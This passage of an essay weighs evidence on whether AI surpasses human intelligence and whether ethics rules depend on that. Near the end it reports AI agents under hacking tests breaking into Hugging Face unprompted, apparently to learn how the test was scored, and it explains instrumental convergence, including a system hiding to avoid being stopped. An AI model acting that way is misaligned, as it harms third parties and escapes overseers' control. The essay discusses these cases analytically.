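In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7 pence over the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

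When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

This study doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which doesn't cover cases where people lose nothing, or only a small donation, by being persuaded. But the results do count against their reason for it, that skilled people are already about as persuasive as anyone could be. If that were true, the AI would have had little room to beat world champions. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that speed matters much less in most of life than in chess, but it mattered a great deal in these conversations.

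### Forecasting

On 5 September 2026 an AI for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Entrants forecast many kinds of events, such as whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres.

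One victory in a contest between people and machines is weak evidence about which is better, because somebody has to win. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. He thinks AI systems are now close to the best human forecasters mainly because of how much they can read. He says a model can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, the company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

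Metaculus also runs a more careful comparison, between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports these scores for the bots:

| Season | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
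| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in the summer of 2026 was tiny. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. Still, four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

Choosing the bots carefully also mattered, because a team of all 274, many of them presumably not very good, scored −12.08.

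A tie with a team of professionals is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about geopolitical forecasting, and the Cup tested neither teams nor geopolitics alone. But the prediction has much less room for error than in mid-2025. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could outperform its professionals by mid-2027. A clear win for the bots on political questions over several seasons would refute the prediction.

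### Office work on a computer

Developers now use the term "AI agent" to mean a model that can operate software and carry out a long series of steps by itself. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, tests agents on 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours.

In one task, the agent has to claim back an employee's expenses. It reads a guide to an old-fashioned claims website, works out the right amount from messy receipts, and looks for evidence of the order in an email account and a bank account. The employee's details are in an earlier report. While the agent is working, an email arrives that changes the task, and the records contain an inconsistency that the agent can resolve only by asking the user.

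When the test came out in June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks in full. The same model had scored 83.5 per cent on a version of the original OSWorld, whose tasks typically take a person about two minutes. Agents could usually click the right buttons and write working code, but they forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and failed to check their work. They spent less than 7 per cent of their effort finding and correcting their own mistakes.

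Newer models do better, but how much better is unclear. In November, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page listed Claude Opus 5 twice with the same settings, at 44.3 and 31.4 per cent, which is about 24 or 11 percentage points above Opus 4.8. The two scores may come from different versions of the test, since Steel.dev, which tracks published scores, notes that an August release changed the tasks and the grading. Even the best agent on the leaderboard failed more than half the tasks.

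OpenAI reports a much higher score for Astra on this test, 72.6 per cent, but this is a partial score, which is the share of a task's checkpoints that an agent passes. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. An agent that passed each one 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would have a partial score of 95 per cent but would complete only about a quarter of the tasks. Anthropic's own figure for Claude Fable 5.1, 41.7 per cent, counts complete tasks, but the company modified some of the tasks and the grading.

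People set the standard here much as the panels did for the ARC puzzles. Two annotators worked through each task to make sure it was possible. People make mistakes on routine paperwork too, and this check didn't measure how often an ordinary office worker would get all 27 checkpoints right.

METR's results seem at first to contradict these findings that leading models fail at most office tasks that take people less than two hours. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. In its table of January 2026, the time horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though METR later lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May it estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

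Mythos is a different model from those on the leaderboard, but the kind of task probably matters more. A programming problem can take a person all day and still have clear instructions, and the computer reports an error when the code doesn't work. The expenses claim is much shorter, but some of the information is missing and nothing warns the agent when it has misunderstood. A time horizon therefore describes a model's ability at tasks like METR's, and we can't assume that a model with a 16-hour horizon could do any two-day job.

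METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. As with the spelling test, a set of tasks can't distinguish between models that complete nearly all of them.

### Research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and internet access. The original authors then graded the agent's two papers as if reviewing for the conference. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

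The agents did all the engineering without help. They also proposed approaches close to those the human researchers had taken, but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts dozens of times but never received an acceptance, and they usually responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. They finished with hours to spare and more than half the money unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

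The study is small, and its obvious weakness is that the graders knew a machine had written the papers and had spent months answering the same questions in their own way. Kapoor and Narayanan, who took part in the study, had also argued publicly that AI is a normal technology. But the researchers released the reviews and the one agent paper that they could make public, so that other experts can judge for themselves. They also repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar results. They had not yet tested Opus 5 or Fable 5.

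The standard was also high, since most people couldn't write a publishable paper on machine learning in six days, or even with six years. The study therefore compares machines with specialists and provides very little evidence about how they compare with the average person.

Kirgis and colleagues mention other experiments in which agents beat human experts at AI research, for example at making a small language model train faster. In those experiments, a computer could score every attempt. With such scoring, an agent can make hundreds of attempts and keep the best, but it needs more judgement to decide whether a question is worth asking or whether an experiment has answered it.

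### Which arguments the results refute

The mathematical results show that a language model can do more than repeat what people have already written. No one had published solutions to the Erdős problems when developers collected the training data, and the agents in Epoch's test had no access to the internet. The proofs combine methods that people invented, but so do most proofs by mathematicians.

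The manuscripts don't refute Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem. Lean follows fixed rules, so there are truths of arithmetic it can't prove, and proving something else doesn't change that. The manuscripts also don't refute Deutsch's claim that people can understand anything that can be explained, but they may eventually test it. If Lean confirmed a proof and the best mathematicians still couldn't understand it after years of trying, his claim would seem much less plausible.

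Agents often fail when an email arrives in the middle of a task, which gives some support to Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines would fail when circumstances change. But the best bots are roughly equal to professionals at forecasting, where every question is about a situation that has not happened yet. Opus 5 also completed more tasks in full than Opus 4.8, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent barrier.

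We can't infer much from these results about work that requires a body, because every task involved can be done at a desk.

### Why many victories don't add up to one

Counting the fields in which machines are ahead is an unreliable way to judge whether they have surpassed people overall, partly because we can define a field as broadly or as narrowly as we like. Mathematics might count as one field or as fifty.

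Many jobs require several abilities. Suppose a job has ten steps, and a machine does nine of them perfectly but gets the tenth right only a third of the time. It will finish the job a third of the time. A person who gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will finish it about 60 per cent of the time, despite being worse than the machine at nine of the steps.

Astra's results are similarly uneven. It solved nearly all of Tier 4, but its best score on Snorkel AI's list for MBABench 2.0, a test of building financial models in spreadsheets, is 15.8 per cent. No other system on the list scored higher.

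A machine shouldn't have to beat us at everything to count as more intelligent than us, since we count as more intelligent than dogs without matching their sense of smell. A machine that was far better than people at science, medicine and engineering might reasonably count as more intelligent overall even if it made mistakes with expenses claims.

The victories so far also came from different systems. An unreleased OpenAI model wrote the 722 manuscripts, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the money for Save the Children, and a specialised forecasting system won the Metaculus Cup. Many of these systems rely on similar general-purpose models, so one of them might be able to do all three, but these experiments didn't test that.

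## What the public believes and why people resist the idea

In American and British polls, people who expect machines to become more intelligent than humans outnumber those who doubt it. But when pollsters ask about certain kinds of work, such as therapy or judging court cases, the doubters far outnumber the believers.

### Will AI become more intelligent than people?

In March 2025 the polling company YouGov (2025) asked 1,132 American citizens how likely it was that AI would "eventually become more intelligent than people". Thirteen per cent said it already was, and another 47 per cent thought it very or somewhat likely. Twenty-four per cent thought it unlikely, and 17 per cent weren't sure.

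In the same poll, 60 per cent thought AI was already more intelligent than people or probably would be, while 37 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that it would end the human race. So at least 23 per cent held this view of AI's intelligence without being concerned about extinction.

British opinion seems to be similar. In YouGov's regular poll, *How intelligent Brits think robots are*, about 2,000 adults choose the statement they most agree with. In October 2023, according to TruePublica's *How intelligent do Brits think robots are* (2023), 50 per cent thought robots would be able to develop higher intelligence, 19 per cent thought the opposite, and 18 per cent didn't know. In another YouGov poll, 21 per cent of Britons said robots had already overtaken us, 38 per cent said they would in time, and 20 per cent doubted it. The word "robot" may have affected the answers, because it suggests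 a machine with arms and legs more than a chatbot. Although many Britons expect machines to surpass us, 60 per cent told YouGov in December 2023 that they weren't comfortable with the idea of an AI more intelligent than the average human.

*Close encounters of the AI kind* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2025) reports a January 2025 survey by Elon University in North Carolina of 500 American adults who use chatbots. Forty-nine per cent said the models they used were smarter than themselves, 18 per cent said about as smart, and 20 per cent said less smart. Of the 261 people who also answered a question about the next decade, 53 per cent thought it likely that the models would "surpass human intelligence in the most important ways", and 30 per cent thought it unlikely. The margin of error was 7 points.

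The survey covered only people who used chatbots, about half of American adults at the time. People who think chatbots are stupid are presumably less likely to use them. The two questions also set very different standards. A person can think a chatbot is smarter than they are and still doubt that it will ever be smarter than Einstein.

The belief also predates ChatGPT. In January 2019, GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reported a survey in which the American public gave a 54 per cent chance that machines would, within ten years, do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human.

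All these polls come from two rich, English-speaking countries, so they may be a poor guide to opinion in India or Brazil.

### More intelligent than whom?

In July 2026 YouGov asked 1,110 American citizens whether AI currently thinks better or worse than various people. Compared with the average person, 33 per cent said better, 29 per cent said worse, and 25 per cent said about the same. Compared with the average college professor, 30 per cent said better and 29 per cent said worse. For the average toddler, the share who said better was 45 percentage points higher than the share who said worse.

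Some of the answers reflect respondents' opinions of the people AI was compared with more than their opinions of AI. Respondents put AI ahead of the average person by only 4 points, but ahead of Democrats by 13 and Republicans by 15. Both parties fared worse than the average person because Democrats were much more likely to rate AI above Republicans than above Democrats, and Republicans did the reverse. Similarly, 52 per cent said AI was better at thinking than Donald Trump, and 51 per cent said it was better than Joe Biden. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson was the only public figure on the list whom respondents rated above AI.

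YouGov also asked people to compare AI with themselves, and more said AI was better at thinking than said it was worse. This counts against the simplest psychological explanation of doubt, that people can't bear to admit a machine is cleverer than they are. People who rate AI above themselves may still be proud of humanity's best minds, or of abilities they don't count as thinking.

Opinion also varies with the kind of thinking involved. On factual questions, 44 per cent of respondents rated AI better than people and 18 per cent rated it worse. The split was closer on complex reasoning (33 per cent better, 28 per cent worse), and on creativity more respondents rated AI worse (37 per cent) than better (25 per cent).

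### Particular kinds of work

People are much more sceptical when the comparison is with professionals. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American citizens how AI compares with people who do various tasks for a living, and how it will compare in ten years. Each respondent saw a random 15 of the 22 tasks. The table gives the percentages who said AI was better or worse at nine of the tasks.

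| Task | Better now | Worse now | Better in ten years | Worse in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47 | 19 | 45 | 20 |
| Creating software | 34 | 24 | 37 | 23 |
| Predicting the weather | 33 | 22 | 40 | 20 |
| Scientific research | 26 | 39 | 28 | 33 |
| Diagnosing illness | 22 | 38 | 31 | 34 |
| Driving cars | 14 | 54 | 22 | 41 |
| Writing novels | 13 | 51 | 17 | 45 |
| Conducting therapy | 10 | 55 | 14 | 50 |
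| Complex ethical decisions | 10 | 58 | 13 | 56 |

More people said "better" than "worse" for only four of the 22 tasks, and for only five when asked about ten years from now. They expected surprisingly little change over the decade, especially in ethics and therapy. Views of present-day AI had also changed little since August 2025, when 42 per cent told YouGov that AI was better than professional translators and 29 per cent said it was better at creating software. Both figures had risen by five points by the following spring, while those for therapy and driving had fallen slightly.

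Respondents could expect AI to become more intelligent than people but not better at most jobs without contradicting themselves, because "eventually" could mean in a hundred years and professionals are a higher standard than people in general. Some may also think that a good therapist or judge needs something besides intelligence, such as sympathy or the authority to decide.

### Armer's catalogue

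The polls record what people believe but not why. In 1950, Turing answered a list of objections to thinking machines. In the early 1960s, Paul Armer, who worked on computing at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, wrote the paper "Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines". He also answered objections, but he was more interested than Turing in the attitudes behind them.

He called one kind of objection "invidious comparison", meaning a comparison with people that is bound to make the machine look bad. For example, someone told that a program plays good checkers might reply that it can't write a poem. The reply is true, but it is relevant to the claim that the program is as intelligent as a person, not to the narrower claim that it plays checkers intelligently.

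Armer called another objection "superexcellence". One critic would accept that a machine could think only if it proved Fermat's last theorem. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the theorem for three centuries, and none succeeded until Andrew Wiles in the 1990s, so by the critic's standard no human being in Armer's day could think either.

However, an absurd test of whether a machine can think may be a sensible test of whether it surpasses humans. A machine that proved Fermat's last theorem in 1962 would have done something no mathematician could do at the time. Astra's solutions to two Erdős problems are the same kind of evidence, although those problems are far less famous.

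The "obedient slave" idea is the same as Lovelace's objection that a computer only carries out orders. Samuel's checkers program, which learned to play better than he did, is a good counterexample.

Armer also noticed that people change their definition of intelligence as machines improve. Once a machine can do a task, people often decide that the task never required intelligence. Sometimes they do this to avoid admitting defeat, but it can also be a reasonable response to new evidence. After Deep Blue's victory, for example, people were right to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence.

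Armer admitted that rivalry had shaped his own doubts. He also blamed some of the scepticism on people who made exaggerated claims for machines. In 1958, for instance, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took nearly forty. Someone who remembered that prediction in 1970 had a good reason, unrelated to wounded pride, to doubt the next one.

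### The traits that make us human

In five studies with 5,111 people, the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin (2023) tested whether news about AI changes what people consider essential to being human. In the first study, they sorted human traits into those people thought AI shared, such as logic, memory and language, and those people thought were distinctively human, such as humour, beliefs and having a personality.

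In the experiments that followed, some participants read an article about advances in AI, while others read about something else, such as trees, or read nothing. Everyone then rated how essential various traits were to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive traits as more essential than the other participants did. In the last study, mentioning advances in AI was enough to produce the effect.

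Santoro and Monin call this the "AI effect". It resembles the shifting definition that Armer described, but participants only gave more importance to the things they thought machines couldn't do. In their summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Santoro and Monin report that participants did not rate the shared traits, such as reasoning, as less essential.

This could be defensive, but it may not be. If you describe a woman standing next to her twin sister, you'll probably mention the scar on her chin because it distinguishes them, not to protect her from the comparison. Reading about AI may similarly remind people of what distinguishes us from machines, even if they don't feel threatened.

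The experiments also didn't measure whether the participants thought machines could surpass us. A person can consider a sense of humour essential to being human and still expect machines to outdo us at science. The participants read their articles in the months before ChatGPT became well known, and Santoro and Monin ask whether people who now use such tools every day would react the same way.

### Moral reasoning from an unknown source

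Ethics is one of the fields in which people are most reluctant to rate AI highly. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) examined how people judge moral reasoning when they don't know its source.

Researchers showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages. Each passage explained why an act was or wasn't wrong, such as robbing someone at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair. For the other, the researchers had picked the best answers from 68 undergraduates on an introductory philosophy course. Participants said which writer seemed more intelligent, virtuous, trustworthy and so on, or that they had no preference. The researchers didn't tell them that a machine had written any of the passages, and only seven guessed.

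For each quality, a participant's score was the number of times they chose the student minus the number of times they chose GPT-4. The median score for intelligence was −3, which a participant could get by choosing GPT-4 five times, the student twice and neither three times. GPT-4 also came out ahead on virtue, fairness, trustworthiness and rationality, and people agreed with it more often. There was no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias.

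The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked participants to pick it out. Four in five participants were right more than half the time. Many said they noticed differences in length and word choice, but Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the quality of GPT-4's answers may also have given it away, just as a machine can fail Turing's game by being too good.

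Near the end of the study, participants rated how likely it was that a computer could ever "surpass a human in moral intelligence", from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The average was 2.62, a little below the midpoint of 3 (somewhat).

These people preferred the machine's moral reasoning and then doubted that a machine could be better than us, but they were not necessarily prejudiced. Writing a better paragraph than an undergraduate is a small part of moral intelligence. A wise person also notices when a friend is in trouble, knows when to keep quiet, and does the right thing when it means giving something up. The question also didn't specify which human the computer would have to surpass, and some participants may have been thinking of the wisest people they knew.

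An average of 2.62 indicates only mild scepticism, and individual answers varied widely. Participants answered the question only once, so nobody can tell whether the experiment changed their minds. Researchers would learn more by showing people how often they had preferred the machine's answers and then asking again.

### Judging a machine's logic

Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, looked for bias in how people judge an AI's arguments. They asked 129 students at a Chinese university to rate the logic of two extracts about family upbringing and critical thinking in Chinese children. Baidu's chatbot Wenxin Yiyan had written one extract, and a student had written the other.

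The researchers considered the chatbot's extract clear and well organised, but it lacked examples and its evidence was made up. They considered the student's extract lively but opinionated and badly argued. About 54 per cent of participants rated the student's extract higher, about a quarter preferred the chatbot's, and the rest rated them equally.

Participants who preferred the student's extract often mistook its fluent style for good logic and missed the logic in the chatbot's. Those who preferred the chatbot's extract did not notice that its evidence was invented. One participant wrote, "Oops, the first one was written by AI, but I prefer the first one."

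Cun and colleagues conclude that people's opinions of AI bias their judgement of its logic, and they attribute this to anthropocentrism. But they describe bias in both directions, and anthropocentrism doesn't easily explain why a quarter of the students judged the AI too generously.

The design is also weak. Students read only one pair of extracts, and the two differed, so a student who disliked the chatbot's may simply have disliked that piece of writing. The researchers didn't tell students which extract the chatbot had written, but about nine in ten identified it when asked.

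In a second study, 233 students rated the extracts and answered questions about AI writing in general. The researchers report that students' opinions of AI's logic predicted their ratings. But their table shows the opposite of what they conclude, because the students who rated the chatbot's extract higher had the lowest average opinion of AI's logic, 3.46 out of 6, compared with 3.76 for those who rated it lower. The column headings may be swapped, but until someone clears this up, the study is very little evidence of bias. Even with the headings corrected, it would be hard to tell whether a low opinion of AI made students dislike the extract or a bad extract gave them a low opinion of AI.

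In a better experiment, researchers would give everyone the same text and tell a random half that a person wrote it and the other half that a machine did. If the second half rated it lower on average, the label would be the only plausible reason.

### Whether a motive refutes a belief

If better experiments showed that many people doubt AI can surpass human intelligence because they dislike the idea, this would explain their doubt but wouldn't show that they are wrong. A mother may think her daughter is the best violinist in the school because she loves her. She may be right, but we would have to hear the students play to find out.

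A speaker's motives matter more when we have only their word to go on. If a garage owner says your car needs new brakes, and you know he tells every customer this, his statement is no evidence about your brakes, though they may still be worn out. If he takes off the wheel and shows you the worn pads, his motives no longer matter. Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem is like the worn pads, because anyone can examine its steps. A celebrity's remark that no machine will ever match the human spirit is more like the garage owner's unsupported word.

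People who believe in machine superiority have motives too. AI companies raise money by promising very capable machines, and researchers like to think that their work will change the world. Somebody with a serious illness may hope that a superintelligence will cure it. The OpenAI manager who announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, which people had in fact already solved, may have wanted the claim to be true. Such a motive doesn't count against the solutions that Lean has since verified.

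Both sides have motives, so pointing them out does little to settle whether AI can surpass human intelligence. Polls do little to settle it either. If 60 per cent of Americans expect AI to become more intelligent than people, that is weak evidence that it will, because most of them know little about how it works.

### How to recognise reasoned doubt

Motives are hard to observe, but we can observe how people treat evidence. It is a good sign when doubters name in advance a result that would change their minds, as Narayanan and Kapoor did when they predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting. Armer's critic also named one, proving Fermat's last theorem. That was an absurdly high standard for thinking, but he couldn't have dismissed such a proof afterwards as only a trick.

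The commitment has to be specific enough to test. "I'll believe it when a machine is truly creative" is no use unless the speaker says what would count. "I'll believe it when a model writes a novel that wins a major prize from judges who don't know who wrote it" is much better, because it specifies the task, the standard and who will decide.

Some reasoned doubts can't take this form. Lucas's argument, for example, is mathematical, so no test score could refute it. But he could still say which step he would have to give up if someone found a mistake in the argument, and whether he would then change his mind about machines. Someone who offers five arguments in turn, and stays just as confident after each is refuted, probably has some other reason for the belief.

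Changing the standard after a machine meets it can be reasonable, as chess shows, but the doubter should be willing to make the same objection when the machine fails. One victory in the Metaculus Cup does prove little, but someone who says so is making an excuse if they would have treated one defeat as proof that machines can't forecast.

Researchers could test this by describing an experiment that compares people with an AI, telling half the readers that the AI won and the other half that it lost, and asking everyone how good the method was. Since the method is identical, reasonable readers should rate it about the same on average in both cases. If doubters rated it lower when the AI won and believers rated it lower when the AI lost, both would be judging evidence by whether it supports what they already believe.

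Believers should also have to say what would change their minds. If they blame poor instructions when an AI agent fails to complete an expenses claim, they should predict that it will succeed with better ones, and accept the result if it doesn't. Someone who expects machines to surpass us "eventually" can never be proved wrong, because there is always more time. Khoja makes a more useful forecast, giving AI a 50 per cent chance of scoring at least 95 on *A Definition of AGI* by the end of 2028. A lower score in 2029 wouldn't refute that forecast, but it would be a good reason to ask him what he had overlooked.

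## Whether the need for ethics rules depends on machine superiority

Someone who thinks machines will never surpass humans might conclude that ethics rules (the laws, standards and voluntary commitments on how people build and use AI) don't matter much. Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel had a similar argument in *Science* in 1960, when the most impressive learning machines played checkers.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

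In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener argued that machines can escape our control through speed alone, "even when machines do not in any way transcend man's intelligence". We may not work out why a machine did something until after the damage is done. He compared this to a driver who can't react quickly enough to avoid hitting a wall. He entirely rejected the belief, held by many people in 1960, that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put into it, and that its makers can therefore always step in and change what it does.

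Some of Wiener's examples involve no intelligence. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, and unsold bottles bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy uses magic to make a broom carry water and nearly drowns because he doesn't know how to stop it. Wiener also imagined a machine that learned from war games when to launch real weapons. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might achieve a winning score while the country was destroyed.

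Wiener did not think machines had overtaken us. He expected the brain to remain better at some level for a long time, although that level might keep rising. But he thought the danger would grow as machines improved, and he compared the problem to slavery. A master wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but complete intelligence and complete obedience don't go together.

Samuel replied that September. In the part of his reply reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and does only what people have told it how to do. He adds that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer wrote. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes a fuller version of one sentence, in which Samuel contradicts Wiener by name and says that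 "nothing comes out which has not been put in".

Samuel may well have been right that machines have no will, but this doesn't answer Wiener's examples. The bottle factory has no will, yet it bankrupts its owner by doing exactly what he told it to do instead of what he wanted.

Samuel took machines seriously. His own checkers program had learned to beat him, and in *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) wanted to hand difficult problems over to machines, which he called "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Commenting on an older paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) confidently expected computers to enter many fields that Wiener had thought closed to them. But he also called Wiener's later worries an "almost paranoid obsession" and said that people who shared them were blaming the computer for human failings.

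The 1952 paper is much more relaxed than Wiener's 1960 article. According to Samuel, Wiener was complacent in 1952 because he thought computers would always be severely limited. Wiener therefore seems to have become more afraid of machines as his opinion of them rose, though Samuel thought highly of them and had very little fear.

If the failings are human, as Samuel said, that is a good reason to have rules, because rules apply to people. The laws on running a bottle factory, for example, apply to its owner.

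### Who wants which rules

Landgrebe and Smith, who claim that machines can't equal human intelligence, subtitled their book *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*. Smith explained in an interview (Dormehl 2022, *Why AI will never rule the world*) that a machine can't have a will, so it can't have an evil will, and without an evil will "there's nothing to be afraid of". He added that we can still fear machines in the way we fear guns, because people with evil ends may use them. Landgrebe and Smith have kept their general view, and gave an interview about the book's second edition (Kinsella 2025, *Barry Smith on Artificial Intelligence*).

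The comparison with guns is a good one, but it supports having rules. Guns have no intelligence, yet nearly every country has laws about who may own them and how to store them. Some of these laws are meant to prevent harm that nobody intends, as when a toddler finds a loaded pistol.

Smith and Landgrebe argued against the fear that AI will take over, but they didn't say that rules are unnecessary. Landgrebe's *Certifiable AI* (2022) proposes a way to specify and test AI systems so that people can use them safely in technical work. This isn't a call for new laws, but certification would have little point if AI systems couldn't hurt anyone.

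Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is a normal technology and will remain one for the foreseeable future. They take accidents, misuse and discrimination seriously, and want governments to make society better at preventing harm and recovering from it. They oppose policies that would restrict powerful models to a few companies, partly because such policies concentrate power.

Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), are hostile to the AI industry and regard talk of superintelligence as hype that distracts from what companies are already doing. In 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Gebru, Bender and two colleagues replied that governments should instead require companies to be open about their systems, hold them accountable for the results, and stop them exploiting workers.

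Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, thinks that machines may surpass us fairly soon and that we could lose control of them. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argued that governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, limit their autonomy, and halt work on them if they show dangerous abilities. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate.

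LeCun also expects machines to surpass us eventually, but he doesn't think they will want to rule us. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that people's desire to dominate others comes from our evolution as social animals, and that intelligence alone doesn't produce it. He thinks governments should regulate particular uses of AI but not research.

LeCun is probably right that a very intelligent machine needn't be ambitious, but the usual reply is that it could be dangerous without ambition. A system with almost any goal has some reason to keep itself running and to acquire money or computing power, since these help with most goals. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. The apprentice's broom had no wish to dominate anyone, but it would have had a reason to hide if it had been clever enough to see that the boy was about to stop it. Whether developers can build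 machines that don't reason this way is an open question, though LeCun thinks they can.

We can't infer how strict people want the rules to be from whether they think machines will surpass humans. LeCun expects machines to surpass us and opposes regulating research, while Gebru and Bender doubt the industry's claims about superintelligence and want to restrict companies now.

### The missing premise

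In the argument "AI can't surpass us, so ethics rules don't matter," the conclusion follows only if machines must surpass us to do serious harm.

A machine doesn't have to be more intelligent than people to need ethics rules. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, many of them because faulty accounting software called Horizon showed money missing from their branches. Some went to prison, and others lost their homes or their savings. Horizon wasn't AI, and no one thought it was more intelligent than a postmaster, but it did so much harm because the Post Office and the courts trusted it.

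Somebody could defend the missing premise by taking "serious" harm to mean human extinction. The premise still wouldn't be obviously true, because a machine that was worse than people at most things might still help a terrorist make a biological weapon. This definition would also change the conclusion. If machines could never endanger humanity, we wouldn't need rules to prevent that, but we might still need rules to prevent harms like those Horizon caused.

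A better defence is that we already have laws against most of the harms AI can do. Fraud, negligence, hacking and racial discrimination are illegal whether or not anyone uses a computer. This is a reasonable argument against unnecessary new rules, but it doesn't depend on what machines will be able to do. It depends on how well the old laws work when a program makes the decision. For example, a rejected job applicant can sue an employer for discrimination, but may never learn that a program rejected everyone over fifty.

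### Rules about uses

The European Union's AI Act mostly regulates what people do with AI. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) describes its tiered approach, which bans some uses and closely supervises others that it considers high-risk. Employers, for instance, are generally banned from using AI to infer their workers' emotions. High-risk uses include choosing between job applicants, marking exams and deciding who can borrow money.

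None of these rules depends on the machine being better than a person. An inaccurate program for choosing job applicants does more damage than an accurate one, so some of the rules matter most when the machine performs poorly.

The Act does have additional rules for the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It compares these models with other leading models, not with people, and presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The lawmakers evidently thought more capable models could do more harm, but they didn't have to decide whether any model would surpass humans.

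### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack it. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

This is the sort of case Wiener had in mind. The agents may have had no will of their own, and Samuel could have said that their intentions followed from OpenAI's instruction to do well in the test. That description might be fair, but it would not have helped Hugging Face. OpenAI's report also supports Wiener's point about speed, since the company took until a week after the attack ended to find out that its own agents had probably carried it out.

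The agents were very good at hacking, but they surpassed humans only in that narrow area, if at all. That summer, even the best agents failed most of the time at routine office work. Developers can therefore need strict rules about where and how they test a machine even if it is worse than an office worker at paperwork.

This incident shows that a machine can do something serious that nobody asked for without surpassing humans overall. We can't tell from one incident how often such things will happen, and the harm was much smaller than what Bengio fears.

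### What does depend on superiority

Governments can deal with many dangers by trial and error. They made cars safer by studying accidents and then requiring seat belts, better brakes and stronger doors. This took several decades, and many people died in the meantime, but cars could not interfere with the process, and no single accident could kill everyone.

If a machine could take control away from us, we might not get a second chance to write the rules. They would have to prevent the first disaster, which is much harder than fixing them after one. Large sacrifices, such as delaying useful products, would be justified for rules that made such a disaster less likely. If Landgrebe and Smith are right that machines can't take control, those particular rules would waste money.

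The expected date of AGI matters too, because laws can take years to apply. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the National Law Review reports that a later law postponed the duties on high-risk uses until December 2027 and August 2028. Even the earlier date is more than six and a half years after the proposal. A law proposed in late 2026 that took equally long would apply from the middle of 2033. Someone who expects something close to AGI within a few years, as Khoja does, therefore has a reason to hurry that someone who expects it in 2100 doesn't have.

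#### Whether people can check the machine

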